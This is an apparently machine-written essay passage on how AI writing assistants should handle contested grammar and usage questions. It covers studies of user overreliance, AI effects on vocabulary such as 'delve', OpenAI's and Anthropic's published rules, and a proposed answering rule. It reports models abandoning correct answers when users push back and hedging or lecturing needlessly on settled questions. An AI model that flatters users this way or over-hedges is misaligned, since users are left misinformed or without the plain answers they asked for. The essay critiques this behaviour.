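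## How far users rely on the answer

People who follow bad advice about usage often never find out that it was wrong. If an assistant wrongly tells a user that a sentence can't begin with *hopefully*, the user rewrites the sentence and nobody complains, so the advice seems correct.

Overreliance means accepting an assistant's answer when it is wrong or more certain than the evidence allows. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often people adopt a wrong answer, which doesn't work well when a question has more than one right answer. If a supermarket manager prints "10 items or fewer" on a sign because an assistant advised it, the sign is fine. The manager has relied on the advice too much only if they now believe that *less* would have been an error, and perhaps start correcting it in staff emails.

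On contested usage, a user can rely too much on the assistant by mistaking one defensible form for the only one, or by accepting a rule the assistant made up. The sentence they write may be fine in both cases, so a researcher would have to detect the problem by asking what the user now thinks of the other form. No study seems to have done this.

### What people do with language suggestions

The closest direct test used plain mistakes rather than contested usage. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, had 48 people write a cover letter with an assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical or misspelt text. The participants had little experience of such tools. Half watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a longer one that also explained how it works. The second group accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their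 letters, and Grammarly, a commercial checker, found more errors in their finished text. The researchers had expected this group to be better at catching the mistakes.

Everyone noticed that some suggestions contained errors, so noticing wasn't enough to keep the errors out. The difference between the groups is less certain, because it was reversed in a pilot with eight people. In the pilot, faulty suggestions made up 11% of those accepted by people who knew how the system worked and 22% of those accepted by the others. Rismani and colleagues chose grammar and spelling mistakes because people rarely disagree about them, so the experiment provides little evidence about contested forms.

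Classroom studies show how much AI wording students keep. In English classes for Korean-speaking school students, *When Scaffolding Breaks* (2025) counted 632 sentences that students had built with a language model. Students put 309 of these (48.9%) into their final essays word for word. Of the copied sentences, 82.3% were grammatical, so students evidently copied some mistakes too. Older students may resist more. According to *L2 students' barriers in engaging with form and content-focused AI-generated feedback*, 45 computer science students writing in a second language disputed 22% of ChatGPT's feedback on their essays and ignored another 16%. These figures don't measure overreliance by themselves, because it is sensible to copy a good sentence or reject a bad suggestion.

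In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a research proposal, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion cited references that didn't exist. Another was to put the main hypothesis after a long background section, which is wrong for a proposal and is the closest of the four to a usage question. Students who simply accepted or rejected each suggestion took 65% of the flawed ones and 81% of the sound ones. Almost a third of them accepted all eight, typically in under a minute.

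Other students had to write a reason for each decision. They accepted only 41% of the flawed suggestions, but they accepted 86% of the sound ones, slightly more than students who didn't have to give reasons. Their reasons were often thin. One student accepted the invented references because "extra evidence always nice", and some rejected every flawed suggestion by writing "Not really necessary" each time. An assistant can't demand a written justification from someone who asks where a comma goes, but it can avoid offering to apply all its changes at once.

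### Learning whom to trust

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from experience how reliable an assistant is, using questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. The researchers told each model which answers to argue for, and each participant discussed five questions with one model. Some models had a record of always being right, and others of always being wrong.

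When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. When they didn't see it, the reliable model persuaded them no more often than the unreliable one (38% against 48%). In another of the experiments, participants trusted AI advisers more than human ones (83% against 65%).

These questions had objective answers, and Jones and colleagues could reveal them. Usage questions rarely have answers that can be revealed this way. An editor may send back a sentence that breaks the house style, but people rarely point out that a change was unnecessary. Someone who wrongly believes that a form is forbidden will avoid it and may never discover that it would have been fine. That mistake is therefore probably harder to unlearn than wrongly believing that a form is acceptable.

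### Explanations and sources

An assistant that gives its reasons would seem to help users judge an answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this in an experiment with 308 people, whose design and main analyses they had registered in advance. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, after reading a reply from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources. They then recorded how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

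| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones, but the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot got right. Many participants would probably have given the wrong answer without Theta. The differences between the rows are therefore better evidence of reliance than the percentages themselves.

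Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answer. In one case, Theta's answer was that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but the explanation gave the figures as 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation was inconsistent in this way. But only three of the twelve wrong explanations were, and the researchers hadn't planted the inconsistencies, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other respects.

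Explanations also made people less curious. After a wrong answer with no explanation, 65.3% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, but only 27.6% did after a wrong answer with an explanation. This matters for contested usage because a user would often learn that the other form is acceptable by asking a follow-up question, such as "so is *less* actually wrong?"

The finding about explanations probably carries over to usage questions. Many dubious rules come with a short, memorable reason that makes them more convincing, such as "you can count items, so it has to be *fewer*".

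The finding about sources is less likely to apply to usage questions. Theta's links were real and relevant, whereas models answering usage questions have linked to unrelated pages and attributed invented entries to the official Catalan dictionary. Participants opened a link in only 22–28% of cases where links were available, and several said that just seeing sources made an answer more credible. If users of a language assistant behave the same way, most won't discover that a citation is false, and some will trust the answer more because of it.

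Even a genuine source can mislead when authorities disagree. Forty-five of Kim and colleagues' participants said they had departed from Theta's answer because the linked pages contradicted it. But someone who checks a strict ruling on *fewer* against a strict usage guide will find no contradiction. To show that the question is contested, an assistant would have to link to an authority on each side, or to a dictionary entry that describes the dispute.

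### Saying how sure the answer is

Kim and colleagues summarise several studies that highlighted doubtful parts of a model's reply or added phrases expressing doubt, and report that some of these signals helped people rely on models appropriately and others didn't. A general warning doesn't seem to be enough. All the students in Tao and colleagues' experiment saw a note saying that AI content can include mistakes, and those who didn't have to justify their choices still accepted most of the flawed suggestions. The experiment had no group without the note, though, so the note may have helped a little.

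An assistant answering a usage question may not know what the norm is, or it may know that people disagree about it, and the same phrase can easily blur the two. "I think it should be *fewer*" suggests that one answer is correct and the assistant may have missed it. "Both are standard, but some readers object to *less*" is a confident statement about a disagreement. A user who gets the "I think" answer may look for a more authoritative source and stop at the first ruling they find. Such a hedge could make the user trust the assistant less while leaving them just as sure that only one form is right.

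Confident wording can win people over to a worse answer, as it seems to have done with the outside assessors in SIDN's account of the Dutch pilot. But it can also help accurate answers, so an assistant describing a disagreement will do better to state each part plainly than to scatter "perhaps" and "might" through the reply. If people treat apparent contradictions as a sign of unreliability, as Kim and colleagues found, the assistant should also say who holds each view. For example, "most dictionaries accept it, but your publisher doesn't" sounds less confused than "it's correct, but it's wrong in formal writing".

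### When the user disputes a correct answer

Some users rely on an assistant too little and tell it that a correct answer is wrong. Models often change the answer in response. Kim and colleagues note that many studies have found models changing an answer when someone challenges it, and sometimes when someone merely repeats the question. How often current models do this on questions of usage is unknown.

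The best evidence here of the effect on users comes from programming. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students new to machine learning to repair two faulty models with the help of two chatbots. One chatbot supported the student's beliefs about the fault, and the other corrected mistaken ones. Students did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot and corrected fewer of their misconceptions. Yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference between them.

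The sample is small, and a student debugging a program can see whether its scores improve. Someone who has persuaded an assistant to endorse a false grammar rule gets no such signal, so they may be even less likely to notice the mistake. They may also treat the assistant's agreement as independent confirmation of what they already believed.

Bo and colleagues' method suggests a partial remedy. Before either chatbot replied, a separate model compared the student's message with the solutions and listed the student's misconceptions. Given this list, the underlying model tended to correct them without being told to. A usage assistant could similarly identify the user's claim and check it before deciding whether to agree. Unlike Bo and colleagues' system, it wouldn't have the answers in advance, so it would have to look up the norm.

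An assistant also needs to distinguish between kinds of objection. If the user reveals that their publisher bans a form, the recommendation should change. If they say that the official dictionary has a new edition, the assistant should check it. Repeating "no, that's wrong" adds no evidence. Suppose an assistant has said that "10 items or less" is standard English, and the user replies that a teacher taught them it was an error. A good answer would be:

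> Many teachers teach that, and some readers will agree with your teacher. "10 items or less" is still standard English, and most shops write it. If your teacher will be marking this, I'd use "fewer".

The assistant changes its advice for one reader and leaves the fact as it was.

### When advice changes the usage it describes

When many people rely on the same assistant, their choices can alter the language that its advice is supposed to describe. Take the Oxford comma, the one before *and* in "red, white, and blue", which some style guides require and others omit. Suppose 60% of writers use it, and the assistant recommends the commoner form to everyone who asks. If a fixed share of all writers follow this advice each year, whatever they did before, usage changes as follows:

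> next year's share = this year's share + share who follow the advice × (1 − this year's share)

If a fifth of writers follow the advice each year, the comma's share rises from 60% to 68% in the first year and to about 87% after five years. The assistant can truthfully say throughout that most writers use the comma, and its evidence looks stronger every year because of its own earlier answers. Conditional advice weakens this loop because it recommends the comma to people whose readers expect it and recommends omitting it to others.

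The numbers are invented, but AI text is already changing the record of usage. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) of the Pew Research Center, an American research institute, ran about 490,000 English web pages from the past five years through a program that detects AI writing. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of it, as did over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The team also counted features that models favour in pages published since that release. These are the uses per 10,000 words:

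| Feature | First half of 2023 | Second half of 2023 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 42.6 | 55.5 |
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 4.2 | 11.2 |
| Words typical of AI, such as *delve* and *pivotal* | 11.9 | 21.4 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Pew reports a 63% increase in Oxford commas since early 2023, but the increase is 30% if measured from the second half of that year. The starting point matters even more for the AI words, which more than doubled over the whole period but rose by only about a fifth after 2023.

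An assistant that consulted recent web text would find the Oxford comma becoming more common, but models wrote or edited many of those pages, so the increase wouldn't show that people had changed their minds about the comma. Older texts avoid this problem but don't reflect recent changes. In early 2026, a program that detects AI writing flagged 9.4% of .com pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. It had also flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the .edu and .gov pages may contain very little AI text. But they are more formal than most writing, which makes them a poor guide to how people write text messages.

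### Do people pick up the words themselves?

A person can publish the word *delve* because ChatGPT wrote it or because they now use the word themselves. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) makes this distinction and examines unscripted podcast conversations, where speakers can't paste in a model's text.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, did the same on a far larger scale. The current version of their study covers 737,083 hours of podcasts up to April 2026, from which they tried to remove scripted speech. The analysis worked roughly like this:

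1. They asked GPT models to polish texts that people had written, and gave each word a score for how much more often it appeared afterwards.
2. For each word, they built a comparison from other words that the models neither favoured nor avoided, and that had followed a similar course before ChatGPT's release.
3. They measured how far the word then departed from this comparison.

In science and technology podcasts, *delve* appeared in about 44% more episodes than expected between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, while use fell slightly in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that the models favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, and the increase was clear for 13 of them. Words that ChatGPT avoids didn't become correspondingly rarer.

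To see whether talking to a chatbot could cause such a change, the team had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with one. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, for example *mug* instead of *cup*. After three minutes of other tasks, participants described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

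Participants spoke only minutes later, and *mug* and *cup* carry little prestige, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone's vocabulary changed permanently. On the other hand, the chatbot never recommended a word. An assistant that calls one form correct might have a stronger effect, or might prompt people to think about the choice and resist the recommendation.

Speakers seem to resist AI's influence on their vocabulary once they notice it. The use of *delve* peaked around the middle of 2024, then fell. In the last six months of the data, it was 15% below the expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a general sample. The use of *boast*, *meticulous* and *showcase*, which have attracted less mockery, remained elevated. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid *delve* when it became known as an AI word. OpenAI's newer models also used it less, so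 the two causes are hard to separate.

### How "delve" became suspect

The best-known attack on the word "delve" came in April 2024, when the American investor Paul Graham posted that its use in a stranger's email proposing a project was a sign that ChatGPT had written the text. The post drew over 17 million views and many angry replies, some of which Ugwuanyi collects. Several replied that they had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before AI. One pointed out that people who learn English mainly from books naturally use bookish words. Others feared that lecturers who already suspected foreign students of cheating would now have another excuse.

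Later that month, the Guardian journalist Alex Hern wrote that *delve* is much more frequent in Nigerian business English than in British or American English, and that African workers who helped to train ChatGPT had passed it on. Hern called it "the final indignity" that African English would now sound like AI.

Ugwuanyi checked the frequency of *delve into* in a large corpus of online news. It stayed between 1.47 and 1.69 uses per million words from 2018 to 2022, then jumped to 4.68 in 2023. The highest rates were in Asian countries, including Malaysia, India and Hong Kong, and Nigeria and Ghana were not among the leaders. This undermines the idea that *delve* is a distinctively Nigerian word. It doesn't quite refute Hern, because news isn't business correspondence, and Nigerians could use the word more than Britons or Americans without having one of the highest rates. The objection to Graham's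 post depends only on *delve* having been ordinary formal English in Nigeria, which nobody has disproved, and not on its being especially common there.

The suspicion is also out of date. Yakura and colleagues found that later GPT models tend to remove *delve* from texts they edit, so the word is now much weaker evidence of AI authorship than it was when Graham complained. A user who asks whether to avoid it in a job application could get this answer:

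> "Delve" is ordinary formal English, and using it doesn't show that AI wrote your letter. Some readers still associate it with ChatGPT, though. If that worries you, "look closely at" is a safe alternative, but you don't need to change it if it's the word you'd normally use.

As with *less*, telling everyone to avoid the word would help keep people suspicious of it. People who learned it at school would also have to change their English because of how a chatbot used to write.

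### What dictionaries and schoolbooks already did

Influence of this kind is much older than AI. Schools turned Robert Baker's preference for *fewer* into a rule, and the Nigerians who defended *delve* had learned their formal vocabulary from teachers. Dictionary editors study usage and then publish books that people follow, so, like an assistant, they influence the usage they take as evidence. Anyone who objects on principle to an assistant's influence would also have to object to that of schools and dictionaries. Shared norms also help strangers understand each other.

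Yakura and colleagues see chatbots as successors to printing and broadcasting, but point to some differences. A few companies supply most of the models, so one model's habits can reach hundreds of millions of people in separate conversations. In a simple simulation, a source with many connections spread its preferred word far more widely than an ordinary speaker equally resistant to switching words, and it reached people who had no direct contact with it. The influence is also hard to see, as the picture game showed. Critics can quote a dictionary's printed judgements and date each new edition, whereas a model can spread the Oxford comma just by using it.

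Developers can change a model's habits in months, whereas a bad rule in a schoolbook may last for generations. Use of *delve* rose and fell in under four years. But removing one conspicuous word may leave dozens of less noticeable preferences in place, and users are unlikely to complain about ones they haven't noticed.

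## Writing the rule for the assistant

Large developers already publish rules for how their models should handle disagreement, so a rule about usage has to fit with those and be more specific. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants models to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. But a model left to its own judgment on usage may favor the standard and American forms it learned to prefer in training.

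### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec, whose current version dates from 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), objectivity remains a strong default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one based on a guess that they would like it. OpenAI has dropped most of its detailed style rules, and the model should now adapt its style to what people prefer.

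OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that hints in a conversation are enough to change the model's tone, but only an explicit instruction can change its truthfulness or objectivity, so that everyone can see the change. This distinction is useful for questions of usage. If a user mentions a strict editor, the assistant can take the hint and recommend *fewer*, but it shouldn't tell that user that *less* is bad English and tell a more relaxed user that it's fine.

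The October 2025 version gives more detail. OpenAI has since replaced it, but Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. In the October version, OpenAI (2025) asked the model to give evidence on factual questions, and to give context without taking a stance on most moral ones. Where people disagree, the model should describe the significant views fairly and give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidence. Where there is no valid opposing view, it should answer plainly. If asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, for example, it should say that of course they should. OpenAI counts the reply "This is a complex question with many differing perspectives" as a violation.

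The current version also limits how far the model may second-guess the user. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but the decision is the user's. By the same reasoning, a user who asks for a ruling on a comma should get one, even if an explanation would teach them more.

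Businesses that build products on the models can give instructions that outrank the user's. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a business has told the model never to use the word *delve*. A user asks whether the model is allowed to say it, and the approved reply is "Nope, I can't say that word." This reply follows the ban and discloses it without suggesting that anything is wrong with the word.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

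Anthropic trains Claude with *Claude's constitution*, the company's final authority on how Claude should behave. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should give balanced information on political questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and generally not volunteer political opinions. Operators, the businesses that build on Claude, can adjust these defaults within limits. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action.

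Anthropic can also issue more specific guidelines. *Claude's new constitution* gives medical advice as an example of a subject these guidelines might cover, and adds that they should never conflict with the constitution. A rule about contested usage could be one such guideline.

In one of the constitution's examples, an operator has told Claude to use only formal English, and a user wants to speak French. The instruction might be about formality or about the language. *Open problems with Claude's constitution*, a commentary, advises operators to say whether the instruction still applies when users ask for another language. A publisher's instruction to "use the Oxford comma" is similarly unclear, because it could cover the assistant's own writing, its edits to other people's writing, or what it tells staff is correct.

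### What they leave open

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's principles on contested topics address how a model should treat a disputed point of grammar. OpenAI's 2025 examples of objectivity cover taxes, affirmative action and whether to buy a dog from a breeder, but not grammar or spelling. Anthropic's guidance on balance is mainly about politics. A model could reasonably treat *between you and I* as a question of fact, taste or values, and each would lead to a different kind of answer.

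OpenAI has said a little more about manners. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new rulebook includes a section on following social norms. Newsroom America describes this as part of acting with care towards the people affected. That gives GPT a reason to be polite, but it doesn't settle which customs a wedding guest should follow when the advisers disagree.

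### The rule

A rule that fits with both companies' principles could read:

The assistant should first decide whether the question is settled, depends on a language variety or house style, or is contested. It should answer in the first sentence, then name the norm it is applying and the source of that norm, unless all the relevant norms agree. If competent people still disagree, it should say so in one sentence. It should then recommend a form for the likely readers. It should ask the user a question only if the user's reply could change the answer and a wrong guess would cause more trouble than asking.

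To classify a question, the assistant can use the test from the beginning and ask how much people would still disagree if they knew the variety, the publication and the occasion. If it doesn't know, it should look the form up. If it can't do that, it should say which part it is unsure of. OpenAI's 2025 version ranked a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and put a confident wrong answer last. On a contested question, the confident right answer is to say plainly that people disagree and make a recommendation.

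The assistant should begin with the answer to the user's question. If the user asks "Which should I write?", that is the form to use, and if the user asks "Is this wrong?", it is a yes or no. The assistant therefore has to work out its recommendation before it writes anything, although that step comes fifth in the rule.

A few words, such as "in British English" or "according to your style guide", are usually enough to name the norm. The assistant should cite a dictionary or guide only if it has opened the entry.

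For most users, the assistant can describe the disagreement in one sentence and give more detail if asked. It should specify who disagrees, since "some examiners mark it wrong" is much more useful than "some people object".

When the assistant recommends a form, it should follow the steps for choosing a variety and give a reason based on the readers. By saying "I'd write *fewer* for this editor," it makes a recommendation without judging whether *less* is correct.

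**Deciding whether to ask.** OpenAI tells its models to weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. This can be written as a rough inequality. The assistant should ask if

> chance that the guess is wrong × cost of a wrong guess > cost of answering the question

Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that a user wants British spelling. In an email, a wrong guess might take a minute to correct, so guessing loses an average of 0.2 × 60 = 12 seconds. Answering a question might take the user 20 seconds, so the assistant should guess. If the text is for an engraved plaque that would take five hours to replace, guessing loses an average of one hour, so the assistant should ask. These numbers are invented, and no assistant will know the real ones exactly, but the two cases differ enough that rough estimates will do.

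If the assistant states its assumption, the user can catch a wrong guess. When someone asks about colleges in Rochester, OpenAI wants the model to answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant a different Rochester. The assistant has no reason to ask a clarifying question if every plausible reply would lead to the same recommendation.

An assistant that remembers earlier conversations can sometimes avoid asking, but it can also overgeneralise from them. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, under the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the model shouldn't treat a request made in one context as a lasting preference. For example, if someone asked for American spelling in a letter to Boston, the assistant shouldn't assume they want it in a letter to Leeds. An inferred preference also never overrides an explicit instruction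 from the same person or from someone with more authority.

### Which answer for which question

| Kind of question | Example | First sentence | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | *accomodation* or *accommodation* | The correct form | Usually nothing |
| Settled, with two correct forms | Danish *svor* or *sværgede* | "Both are correct" | Advice to use one consistently |
| Depends on the variety | *prepone* | The answer for the likely variety | What readers elsewhere would expect |
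| Depends on house style | The Oxford comma at a newspaper | The form the newspaper uses | That this is the newspaper's rule |
| Contested | *between you and I* | The recommended form, or a yes or no | Who disagrees, and where the other form is fine |
| Contested and political | *they* for one named person | What is true of current usage | How the people involved may react, leaving the value question to the user |
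| Manners | Asking to bring a partner to a wedding | What to do | How much expectations vary, and what would change the advice |

A question can fit two rows. If a newspaper has a rule about singular *they*, its reporters need to know that rule first, and most of them won't need an explanation of the political dispute.

### Defaults for three kinds of user

**Learners** need to know whether what they wrote was a mistake. *I am agree* is one, and the assistant should say so and give *I agree*. But many native speakers say *If I was rich*, though some teachers accept only *If I were rich*. By default, the assistant should recommend the form that the most readers accept, here *were*, and add that the learner's version is common. If it only corrected the sentence, the learner would think *was* is the same kind of mistake as *I am agree*. A long account of the subjunctive would be even worse for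 someone struggling with the sentence. If the learner is preparing for an exam, the exam's variety of English takes priority.

**Professionals under a house style** should get the house's form first, even where the assistant would otherwise recommend something else. The assistant should describe the rule as the house's own, for example "Our style is to leave out the Oxford comma", and shouldn't say that the Oxford comma is wrong, because that is false. A business that deploys an assistant for its staff should say whether the style covers the assistant's own prose, its edits or both. If the business hasn't said, the assistant can reasonably follow the style in both, but it should still answer truthfully if staff ask whether the other form is good English.

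**Users who ask for one word** should get one word whenever it wouldn't mislead them. One of OpenAI's 2025 examples takes this quite far. A user asks whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, and allows only yes or no. The approved answer is "Yes", although some people might find it offensive. But a request for brevity doesn't permit a false answer. If someone asks for a yes or no on whether *travelling* is spelled correctly, and nothing shows where the readers live, the assistant should answer "Yes, in British English".

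### Four model answers

OpenAI illustrates its principles with short examples, often on hard questions, that usually include a good answer and a bad one. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples are too easy to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The first example here is easy on purpose, because assistants can overcomplicate easy questions, but the others require some judgement.

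**A settled spelling.** A user asks whether it's *accomodation* or *accommodation*:

> "Accommodation", with two c's and two m's.

Every variety of English spells the word this way, so the assistant doesn't name a norm or cite a dictionary. The reminder about double letters is optional, but it is quick to read and may save the user from asking again. A bad answer would begin "The generally preferred spelling is...", which implies that some people prefer another spelling.

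**A regional variant.** A user in Mumbai asks whether *prepone* is a real word. They want to use it in an email to colleagues in India and Canada about moving a meeting to an earlier time:

> Yes, "prepone" is a normal word in Indian English. Your Canadian colleagues may not know it, so I'd write "Can we move the meeting to an earlier time?"

The first sentence answers the question according to the user's own variety of English, and the second takes the readers into account. A bad answer would be "*Prepone* isn't standard English. Use *move up*." The email would be fine, but the assistant would also be telling the user that an ordinary word in their own English doesn't count as standard. If all the readers were in India, the assistant could stop after the first sentence.

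**A disputed construction.** A user writing a cover letter asks whether *between you and I* is correct:

> I'd write "between you and me". Usage guides recommend it, and an employer may take "I" for a mistake. Many educated people do say "between you and I", so it's less likely to stand out in conversation.

This case is difficult because the usage guides that Smith compared mostly uphold the rule against *between you and I*, but competent speakers have used the construction for centuries. Shakespeare has a character write that "all debts are cleared between you and I" in *The Merchant of Venice*. The assistant is therefore firm about the letter and milder about speech.

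The assistant leaves out Shakespeare's example because it won't affect whether the user gets an interview. It also leaves out the popular theory that people say *I* here because teachers corrected them for saying *me and you went*. If the user had asked "is it actually wrong?", the answer could begin with "That depends on who you ask" and then cover this history.

**A request for a bare ruling.** A user asks, "*Different from* or *different than*? One word, please":

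> From.

Usage guides disagree about *different than*, but nearly everyone accepts *different from*, so the one-word answer "from" is good advice, and it makes no claim about *than*. If the user asked "Is *different than* wrong? Yes or no", the best one-word answer would be "No". An assistant that answered "Yes" because it prefers *from* would turn a recommendation into a false statement.

### How answers go wrong

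The first failure to look for is false doubt, which means hedging on settled matters. The signs are words such as "generally", "typically" and "preferred" attached to a form that has no accepted alternative, or a mention of "differing views" with no indication of who holds them. A developer can cause this by accident if most of the examples in a rule are about contested usage, because the model may learn to treat every question about language as contested. This is partly why the model answers include the settled spelling.

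Lecturing on linguistics is easier to spot. The user has to read about the history of English, or about prescriptivism, before finding out what to write. Sometimes the lecture is moral, as when someone asks about *whom* and the assistant replies that grammar rules exclude people. Similarly, in one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, someone asks whether it's okay to celebrate Independence Day, and the bad answer turns into a call for critical reflection on the nation's history. The good answer begins with "Absolutely!" A simple check is to delete everything after the first two sentences of an answer about usage and see whether the user could still act on it.

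False balance presents two positions as equally strong when they aren't. Here is an example about the cover letter:

> Both "between you and me" and "between you and I" have their supporters, so it comes down to personal preference.

Each half sounds tolerant, but the applicant doesn't learn that one form carries a risk and the other carries almost none. False balance can also favour the traditional side. An assistant that gives equal space to the people who accept *hopefully* and the few who still condemn it makes the objection look more common than it is. The sign of false balance in both cases is that the answer omits how many people hold each view and which readers hold it.

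A hidden preference is the hardest failure to detect because every sentence in the answer may be true. In OpenAI's example of a bad answer about dogs, the assistant says that people often consider adoption better and gives three reasons to adopt, but none to go to a breeder. An assistant can do the same with usage by quoting only the critics of a form. Its choice of words can also reveal a preference, as in "*Prepone* is technically acceptable" and "careful writers still use *whom*", or when it calls one form "proper" and the other "common". Other preferences show up only across many answers, as when an assistant mentions controversy over *they* but never over *chairman*.

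### Can any rule be neutral?

One objection is that nobody can write a neutral rule, because choosing a default means taking a side. The rule above is open to this objection at several points. It relies on "competent people", and somebody has to decide who they are. It recommends a form for "the likely readers", which usually means that people with prestige keep their preferences. If the assistant gives each view attention in proportion to its acceptance, as OpenAI's 2025 version asked, a form used by a small community will always get less attention than the standard one. Dictionaries and style guides count as reliable sources, but speakers of the standard variety wrote most of them.

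Declining to answer a usage question isn't neutral. OpenAI made a similar point about politics in 2025, when it wrote that refusing to discuss a polarising subject endorses the status quo. An assistant that declined to choose between *himself* and *hisself* would leave the user with whatever their teacher or employer already believes. OpenAI also concedes that deciding what counts as helpful and safe involves value judgments that a more intelligent model couldn't settle by itself.

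The usual reply is that defaults don't have to be neutral if people can see and change them. OpenAI publishes its defaults, and users can override many of them by asking. The new version goes further for personal context. KIberblick reports that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation, and that the model should fully and correctly answer questions about how it used context.

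This reply is reasonable, but it works much better for some users than for others, because people can change a default only if they know there is an alternative. A user who already knows that *prepone* is normal Indian English can ask for Indian English, but one who has just heard that it isn't a word has no reason to. Including "in Indian English" in the answer might help that second user, while publishing the default in a long document won't. This is the main reason for the third step of the rule, and why the assistant should name the norm even when nobody asks.

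Someone other than the user may also change the default. In another of OpenAI's examples, a business instructs the model to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know this. A campaign group could similarly deploy an assistant that calls singular *they* an error. The model may decline to reveal instructions that the business marks as confidential. OpenAI commits not to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but it gives other businesses more freedom. A usage rule could reduce the problem by having the assistant attribute any such ruling to the service, as in "this service's style is to avoid it", though a business could override that too.

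Disclosure also has to be accurate. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. Models have applied American norms when asked for British English, and an assistant might do the same after saying that it is using British norms. The disclosure would then make the answer more misleading, because the user would trust that it followed British usage.

The objection is therefore right that no default is neutral between all norms, but that doesn't make all defaults equally biased. An Indian and a Canadian could both accept that *prepone* is normal in India and unfamiliar in Canada, whichever word they prefer, but they couldn't both accept that it "isn't a word". The assistant's recommendation will still favour somebody, usually the reader with more power, but the user can reject it more easily if the assistant has given the real reason for it.

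People outside the large companies can also write their own defaults. OpenAI has put the Model Spec in the public domain, and KIberblick suggests it as a template even for teams that don't use OpenAI's models. A language association in Nigeria or the Netherlands could write a version that starts from its own variety and give it to any assistant that accepts instructions. The association would still have to check that the assistant follows those instructions.

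## Testing whether answers are neutral and helpful

A developer who writes a rule for usage questions has to check whether the assistant follows it. Most language tests are little help because they use answer keys, which only work for questions with one right answer.

### What ordinary benchmarks leave out

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 models on grammar and translation in 30 languages. For the grammar part, professional linguists wrote sentences designed to fool a model, and the researchers kept 100 for each language, half of them with an error. The model had to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a sentence had any grammar or spelling issues.

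The linguists were told to avoid "stylistic issues, neologisms, or anything that could be debated". They also had to leave out rules that had changed recently and forms that authorities have come to accept. The researchers chose the languages in a similar way. They excluded Kurdish, for example, because it has two competing standards and two writing systems.

This suits a test of whether models can spot errors, since nobody can blame a model's failure on a disputed answer key. But a model could get full marks without recognising a contested question, and the one-word format gives it no way to mention disagreement.

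The test still includes some debatable usage. Its English sentences cover points of formal American writing, such as *were* instead of *was* in unreal conditions and the subjunctive in *it is important that he go*. A British writer might well prefer *that he should go*. The prompt specifies the language but not the level of formality, so a model that accepted *was* as ordinary spoken English would lose a mark.

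The results suggest that ordinary mistakes are no longer the main difficulty. On the sentences chosen to fool models, the best score was 0.36, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On a separate set of more typical errors, five of the same model set-ups scored between 0.68 and 0.94. So when a leading model hedges about a common mistake, it is probably because it tends to hedge too much, not because it can't recognize the mistake.

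### Choosing and labelling the questions

The test questions should be ones that people really asked, because test writers tend to think of famous disputes like the split infinitive. Advice services and forums are good sources, as are an assistant's own logs if the users agree. The 70,000 forum questions that Behzad and colleagues collected are free to reuse, but they have been public for years, so models may have learned the answers. The forum's answers also can't serve as the answer key, because two of the researchers checked 250 of them and found that about 8% didn't fully address the question.

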